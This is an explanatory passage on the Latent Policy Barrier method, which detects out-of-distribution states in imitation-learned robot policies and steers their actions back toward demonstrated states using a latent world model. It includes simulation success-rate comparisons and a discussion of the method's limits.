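An agent that detects an unfamiliar state can also change its own action instead of calling an expert or a larger model. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) applies this approach to robot policies that learn by imitating demonstrations. These policies tend to make small errors that lead to states absent from the demonstrations, where they make larger errors.

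The method encodes every demonstrated observation with the policy's own image encoder. During a task, it computes δ, the squared distance from the current latent state to the nearest demonstrated one.

If δ is below a threshold, the robot carries out the policy's action unchanged. Otherwise, a learned latent world model predicts where the proposed actions will lead, and the method adjusts them in the direction that reduces δ for the predicted state. The policy produces actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, often in 100 steps. Sun and Song adjust the actions only in the last few steps, such as the final ten, because earlier versions are too noisy for useful predictions.

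The world model has to predict what happens in situations the demonstrations don't cover, so Sun and Song trained it on the demonstrations and on attempts by unfinished versions of the policy, which made many kinds of mistakes. These attempts needed no human corrections or labels. The policy learned only from the demonstrations, so it did not imitate the mistakes.

The next table gives success rates in simulation. The middle column is for a policy retrained on both the demonstrations and the successful attempts, which is another way to use the extra data.

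| Task | Demonstrations only | With successful attempts added | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 79% | 85% |
| Tool Hang | 27% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Libero-10 (ten tasks) | 65% | 71% | 75% |

The method raised success by 9 to 17 percentage points over imitation alone. Some of that gain came from the additional data, since the method's advantage over the retrained policy was 0 to 10 points. However, retraining requires knowing which attempts succeeded.

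Using latent distance here is less demanding than using it to decide when to call an expert. A false alarm when the robot is deciding whether to call an expert wastes the expert's time, but here it only pushes the robot towards states that the demonstrations covered, which is often harmless. The distance also doesn't have to predict failure accurately, as long as reducing it tends to return the robot to states where its policy works.

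DeepMDP's guarantees don't apply to this distance, because the encoder learned to imitate actions rather than predict rewards. Thresholds and distances are also specific to each encoder. De Pastor proves that one can recode a finite set of latent states without losing information while changing the distances between them arbitrarily. Even multiplying every coordinate by 10 makes δ 100 times as large. If the robot meets a situation that calls for an action nobody demonstrated, steering it towards the nearest demonstrated state may take it away from the solution.
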